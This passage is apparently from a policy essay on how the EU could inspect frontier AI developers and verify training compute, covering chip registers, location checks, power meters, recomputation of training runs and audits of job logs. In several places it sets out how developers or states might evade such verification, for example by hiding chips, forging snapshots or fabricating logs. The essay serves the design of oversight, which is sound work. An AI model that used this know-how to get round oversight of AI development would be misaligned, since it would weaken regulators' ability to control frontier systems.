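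The prospect of legal action may still have helped. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, had told members of the European Parliament about the powers the Commission would gain on 2 August (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). The Commission has not disclosed whether this pressure changed the outcome.

A formal request for Mythos 5 might also have led to a long dispute. Anthropic could have argued that a model available only to selected organisations was not on the EU market. The Commission could have replied that Europeans were already using Fable 5, which has the same underlying model. A negotiated deal avoided that dispute but left no precedent for the next model.

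### An inspector that needs another state's permission

If the US order had still been in force in August, Article 92 would not have solved the EU's problem, because Anthropic would have had to choose between refusing a European demand and breaking an American order. The Commission could have threatened a fine, but a fine would not have given its inspectors access. Threatening to remove the models from the European market would have been pointless because Anthropic had already switched them off.

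Sending inspectors to California wouldn't have helped either, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Inspecting a model on the developer's servers protects the weights from theft but leaves the inspector dependent on the host country's government. The Commission could have appointed an American expert, but US authorities might have objected to the expert sending detailed results to Brussels.

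Platform inspectors face much less of this risk. X and TikTok have to show their feeds to people in Europe, where an inspector can open an account and record what appears. The US government can oppose a fine, as it did when it backed X's court challenge, but an order blocking European inspectors from seeing the feed would also have to block European users.

The EU's plans after the dispute only partly address this dependence. In its July 2026 action plan (Council of the European Union text), the EU acknowledges that advanced cyber capabilities "are mainly developed outside of the Union". It promises guidance on access to such models and a secure testing platform, which Techzine expects by the end of 2026. The European Commission expects a new EU evaluation capacity to be ready in 2027. These measures should make European testers faster and more competent, but the testers will still need access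 to the models.

EU regulation isn't the only cause of the dependence. Britain has a respected testing institute with no power to punish developers, and the US government refused it an exception too.

### Findings shared with one government first

Some governments can also receive findings before others. The Decoder reported that Anthropic shared its July cryptography findings in advance with the US government and industry partners. That head start mattered little, because the two attacks didn't threaten systems in use and Anthropic then published them. It would matter much more if a model found a serious weakness in encryption that people rely on.

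The case for keeping such a finding secret at first would be strong, because banks, hospitals and governments would need time to replace their encryption. But the US National Security Agency both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries don't know about. European authorities would want the details early, to decide which systems to replace first. If attackers can find the same weakness themselves, prolonged secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

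The AI Act doesn't clearly entitle them to that information. Its duty to report serious incidents covers harm that has occurred, so a newly discovered weakness in someone else's encryption may not qualify. The AI Office could request the results under Article 91 as evidence of what the models can do, and would have to keep them confidential under Article 78. But if the US government classified the findings or restricted their export, the developer might face conflicting orders.

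### Does secrecy protect the public or the company?

Critics suspect that companies use security as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Platforms have withheld information that seems harmless. TikTok removed part of its definition of "easily accessible" options from its public audit report, although it's hard to see how an attacker could use the missing text. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

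AI developers have also been selective about who may examine their work. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured evaluations by the UK institute because it has no regulatory power. Developers concerned only about danger would choose testers for their security, regardless of a tester's power to impose fines. The Commission complained that the process for choosing the first outside testers often lacked transparency. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

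This evidence shows that companies benefit from secrecy, but not that they generally invent the dangers. Anthropic published its July attacks on cryptography, and in September it described how its own models broke into outside systems. Redactions at METR may also protect ordinary trade secrets, which the law allows. Governments can misuse secrecy too, and in the dispute over the June order, the company wanted the evidence examined.

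A regulator can separate the two kinds of secret by asking the developer to justify each redaction. A company that redacts a virus protocol should be able to explain the danger to a cleared biologist in a few minutes. If it redacts the number of attempts its model had on a test, it will probably struggle to explain how an attacker would benefit from knowing it.

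## Does anything in algorithm auditing help to inspect computing power?

Staff who have checked a platform's statements against its logs could check an AI company's statements against its computing records in much the same way. Their experience is less useful for finding and counting AI chips, which is more like inspecting a nuclear plant than studying a platform's feed.

### An inventory of chips and a record of their use

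An inspector of compute would want to count and locate AI chips and find out whether they are training a model, serving users or standing idle. *Summary* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that favours preparing for a halt to AI development, adds the question of what the resulting models can do. Answering that requires a model evaluation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to inspect computing power. In its scheme, a company or state first declares its large stocks of chips and what it uses them for. The inspector then has to establish that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules, that the same chips did no other large job, and that there is no hidden stock elsewhere. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

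A violator will target the weakest of these checks. Perfect records from one data centre are of little use if the owner has a second one that nobody knows about. Platform auditors rarely have this problem, because a company can't hide a feed that millions of people use.

Baker and colleagues modelled their scheme on one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. In nuclear accounting, the opening stock plus deliveries, minus whatever left the site, should equal the closing stock. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and sells or scraps 5,000. If inspectors count 112,000 at the end of the year, the owner must explain what happened to the other 3,000. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) extends the comparison by going through the agency's tools one at a time.

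Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while nuclear plants handle powders and liquids that inspectors must measure with some error. But inspectors can detect enrichment because it changes the uranium, whereas a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. An inventory of chips therefore has to come with a record of how they were used.

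### Two estimates of the same training run

An inspector can estimate the size of a training run from the model's design. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the total is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

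The inspector can also start from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform about 10^15 operations a second, and they achieve 40% of that speed in practice, together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would then need about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days, to reach the same total.

If the company's records show 16,000 chips training this model for about 65 days, the two estimates agree. If the chips were busy for 100 days, they could have performed about 5.5 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 1.9 × 10^25 unexplained, nearly twice the AI Act's threshold for a model with systemic risk. If the company says it finished in 20 days, the chips could have done less than a third of the work in that time, and the inspector would look for other chips.

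A gap doesn't prove a violation. Failed runs and small experiments might have taken up the extra 35 days, or the chips might have run at only 26% of their top speed. The estimated length of the run depends heavily on this percentage, called the utilisation rate. The run takes 52 days at 50% and 87 days at 30%. A chip's speed also depends on how many digits it uses for each number. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the first estimate should count only the active parameters.

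Reinforcement learning complicates the first estimate further. In this later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating these attempts. The formula for the first stage doesn't cover that computing, which looks a lot like serving customers.

Comparing the two estimates is a useful check only if they come from different sources. A company that supplies the parameters, the tokens, the number of chips and the dates can easily make them consistent. The inspector needs at least one figure that the company couldn't have altered, such as a meter reading, a delivery record or a cloud provider's invoice.

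### Finding and counting the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out the basic design that later proposals develop. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, developers would keep enough information to prove how they had trained that model, and authorities would monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. Consumer devices would be exempt.

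A chip register would cover the supply chain. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips have gone missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones (1 − 0.99^300). At the speed assumed above, those 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to perform 10^25 operations, so the inspector has time to discover the loss before then.

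The register's main weakness is that existing chips would be hard to add. According to one estimate cited by Baker and colleagues, Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, and inspectors would have to trace the owners of such chips years after the sale. A country with its own chip factories could also keep some of their output off the register from the start.

A location check could show whether a chip has left its declared region without a site visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, since the network may have been busy. The check also fails if the owner can copy the key to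 another machine and answer from there.

Inspectors on site can count the chips. They can also compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors routinely do, and leave tamper-evident cameras behind. But they have to know which building to visit. Baker and colleagues therefore treat searches for hidden sites as a supplement to other methods, and warn that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller sites.

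Outsiders can sometimes estimate a site's capacity without any access to it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They used the number, type and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat four buildings could remove, and therefore how much electricity their computers could use, which came to 286 megawatts. They left out another part of the campus because it had too little cooling for modern AI chips. Water vapour over one cooling tower and blurred colours around moving fans suggested that three of the buildings were running.

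Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these match the performance of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for such comparisons. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

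The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. If an H100 equivalent has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the whole site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 36 days on the central estimate, and in 20 to 80 days across the interval. A treaty inspector would want to visit the site even if its capacity were at the low end of the interval. But the images can't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, and Huawei describes its servers there as suitable for both.

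National totals are harder to estimate. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because some of the largest owners and tenants publish no accounts. Epoch AI also uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips are, in an open database listed on its *Geopolitics of AI* page. Smuggled chips won't appear in customs records, but a country whose visible data centres hold far fewer chips than it appears to have bought would be worth a closer look.

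### Checking what the chips compute

Working chips use more electricity than idle ones, so power sensors can show whether a data centre did more work than its owner declared. The owner might try to hide a second job by claiming that the first was inefficient. In the example above, a company could claim that a 65-day job took 100 days and secretly use the other 35. The inspector can catch this only with a good independent estimate of how fast the declared job should run. Baker and colleagues list making that estimate among the unsolved problems, and expect small undeclared jobs to fall within the margin of error.

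Network taps record a sample of the data that chips exchange. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, while chips that serve separate customers exchange much less with the rest of the data centre, so the traffic should fit the declared job. The fastest connections between chips are often proprietary or built into the same package. Tapping those would require new hardware, and a tap further away captures less. Encrypted traffic is unreadable unless the owner shares the key.

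Recomputation tests the company's account of a training run. The company saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used between them. The inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and checks whether the result roughly matches the snapshot at the end.

Suppose a company divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 5% of them. An inspector who repeats 60 intervals has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the false ones. For the run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, repeating 60 intervals would take 1,000 chips about two months. With 10,000 shorter intervals, it would take the same chips six days, but the company would have to store ten times as many snapshots. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone in those snapshots would fill 8,000 terabytes.

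Exact copies are hard to obtain because small differences in how chips carry out a calculation can add up. So the inspector has to accept approximate matches, and a cheat could try to forge snapshots that pass. Baker and colleagues say countering such forgeries will take further tests, which researchers haven't finished developing. Recomputation also covers only the runs that a company declares.

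The repeated training also needs a computer that both sides trust. In one proposal, the inspector supplies and guards the machines, while the company controls everything that leaves the room. The test can then use the company's weights without the inspector getting a copy. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues more generally that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

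The most precise records would come from the chips themselves. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved software, could force it to keep a signed record of the programs it ran. Several chip makers already sell or have announced versions of the necessary features. But the inspector would be relying on hardware that the inspected party owns and may have manufactured. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

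A stricter version would stop a chip from working unless its licence was regularly renewed. This would enforce a rule as well as verify it, but whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve such a step.

Inspectors can also question the people involved. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini, so a large secret project would probably involve many potential whistleblowers. But a state could reduce the risk of leaks by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. Companies will also need fewer people for such a project as AI takes over more of the engineering, although somebody will still have to build and maintain the data centre.

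| Method | What it could reveal | Likely readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with random checks | Chips missing from declared sites | Feasible for new chips; tracing older ones would take years |
| Location check | A chip that no longer answers from its declared region | Depends on a key that the owner can't copy |
| On-site count and cameras | Undeclared chips in a known building | Usable wherever inspectors have a right to enter |
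| Power sensors | Large undeclared jobs | Simple sensors, but unfinished methods for interpreting them |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared job | Partial versions could be added; the strongest need new hardware |
| Recomputation | A false account of a declared training run | Research stage; tests against forgery are incomplete |
| Records kept by the chip | Which programs the chip ran | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
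| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know and will disclose | Usable at short notice; reliability unknown |

Baker and colleagues made their assessment in July 2025, and engineers may have solved some of the problems since. The bigger gap is the lack of testing against a serious opponent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to evade a verification system, and Baker and colleagues still listed such exercises as necessary a year later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

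### What EU law covers

Under the AI Act, developers count their own training operations and notify the Commission when a model reaches the 10^25 threshold or is about to.

In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six studies by outside experts on general-purpose models, including one on training compute thresholds. The others cover how to categorise models, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can contribute, and whether a model's reach should count towards systemic risk. The studies informed the Commission's guidelines for providers. They address what a compute figure should mean and which models the law should cover, but they don't help the Commission check whether a developer's figure is true.

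No EU body appears to have the right to enter a data centre to count AI chips or check how much computing power was used to train a model. The AI Office can demand access to hosting infrastructure only to evaluate a model, and can inspect premises only when it investigates an AI product that it supervises. In that case, officials might be able to enter the company's data centre in the EU and copy records there. The DSA allows inspections only to check a platform's compliance with the DSA, and Euratom's inspection power is limited to nuclear material.

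The Office can't question the cloud company that owns the chips, so the figures behind both estimates may come from the developer. It could reduce this problem by also asking the developer for its cloud contracts, invoices and job records. Invoices from another company are harder to falsify than an internal summary, especially if tax authorities and financial auditors also have copies.

### How much compute says about capability

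Even a perfect count of operations may not reveal how capable a model is. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more capability from the same number of operations. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) addresses the problem of measuring progress.

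Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan sees value in the measure but points out that it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different data. A limit on pretraining loss alone could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might create its own risks.

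Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the company had been recommending 10^25 since June, which is the EU's threshold. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

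Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a treaty than for the AI Act. The EU can lower its threshold or designate a model individually, and more paperwork for smaller models is a modest burden. A treaty inspector has to find hidden chips, and better algorithms reduce the number that a violator needs. With the hardware assumed earlier, 16,000 chips take about six months to perform 10^26 operations. If new methods cut the work needed for the same capability to a third, about 5,300 chips could do it in that time, and they would be easier to hide.

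A discussion on the forum LessWrong the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), shows how unsettled this is. backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for most proposals that rely on monitoring compute, because chips outside the monitored sites might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest may have taken more than 10^26 operations. A third user concluded that a pause based on monitoring couldn't last as long as its designers had hoped.

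That last view fits what verification researchers had already conceded. Baker and colleagues don't expect any system to prevent violations of a fixed compute limit indefinitely. They think such a system could track the most advanced models for a while, giving governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, openly use compute thresholds as a proxy, because they consider the science of AI safety too immature for an agreement based on proof that a model is safe.

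Inspecting compute has one advantage over testing capabilities, which is that an inspector can detect a large training run in progress, before there is a finished model to test. Total compute is a poor measure of danger, but a reasonable signal that someone should start asking questions.

### What carries over from platform work

The skill that carries over best from platform audits is testing a company's claims against its own records. Researchers compared TikTok's explanations for its recommendations with what the accounts had done, and found that some of the explanations were false. A compute auditor would do the same with jobs on a cluster. If a job is logged as serving customers, there should be matching customer requests.

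*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies limit the share of computing that goes into making models more capable, and prove it with records. Each company would log all its chip-hours, with the user, the time, the type of chip and other details of each job. It would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safeguards, research that improves capabilities, and other research. The company would publish each category's share of its computing, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

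An auditor can also use the arithmetic from training runs to estimate how many chips a company needs to serve its customers. Serving a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model with 400 billion active parameters processes 10 trillion tokens for customers in two weeks, it performs 8 × 10^24 operations. At 10% utilisation, which is a guess, about 66,000 of the chips described earlier could do the work. If the company reported 90,000 chips serving customers, the auditor would ask about the other 24,000, which may be spare capacity for busy hours or may be in use for training.

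Definitions would cause the same trouble as they did in the DSA audits. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and that a company could misclassify such work without explicit deception. Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because the model's practice attempts can look like ordinary use. The platform audits suggest agreeing on the definition and the auditor's tests before the first disclosure, instead of letting each company supply its own benchmark.

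Some of this has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power and announces a plan to let outside evaluators based at the company monitor such figures.

Retention orders would be as useful as they were in the X case. A developer may routinely delete old job logs and snapshots to save space, and nobody can recompute a training run without them. Since the AI Office has no express power to make developers keep records about a model, it would have to negotiate a commitment to keep them before the run begins.

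Log analysis works on platforms partly because the company needs accurate logs to run its business and would find it hard to maintain a second, false set. The same is true of a commercial AI developer that bills customers and schedules thousands of jobs a day. But Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. With additional measures, they argue, the error could fall to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 chips, a 6% error would still leave the equivalent of 6,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 48 days.

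A state that wanted to break a treaty could go further and fabricate logs, invoices and customers. Investigators trained to audit platforms would have little experience of that. They would need to work with people who can read a power meter, recognise a modified chip and check a seal, and who expect the site's operator to have prepared for their visit.
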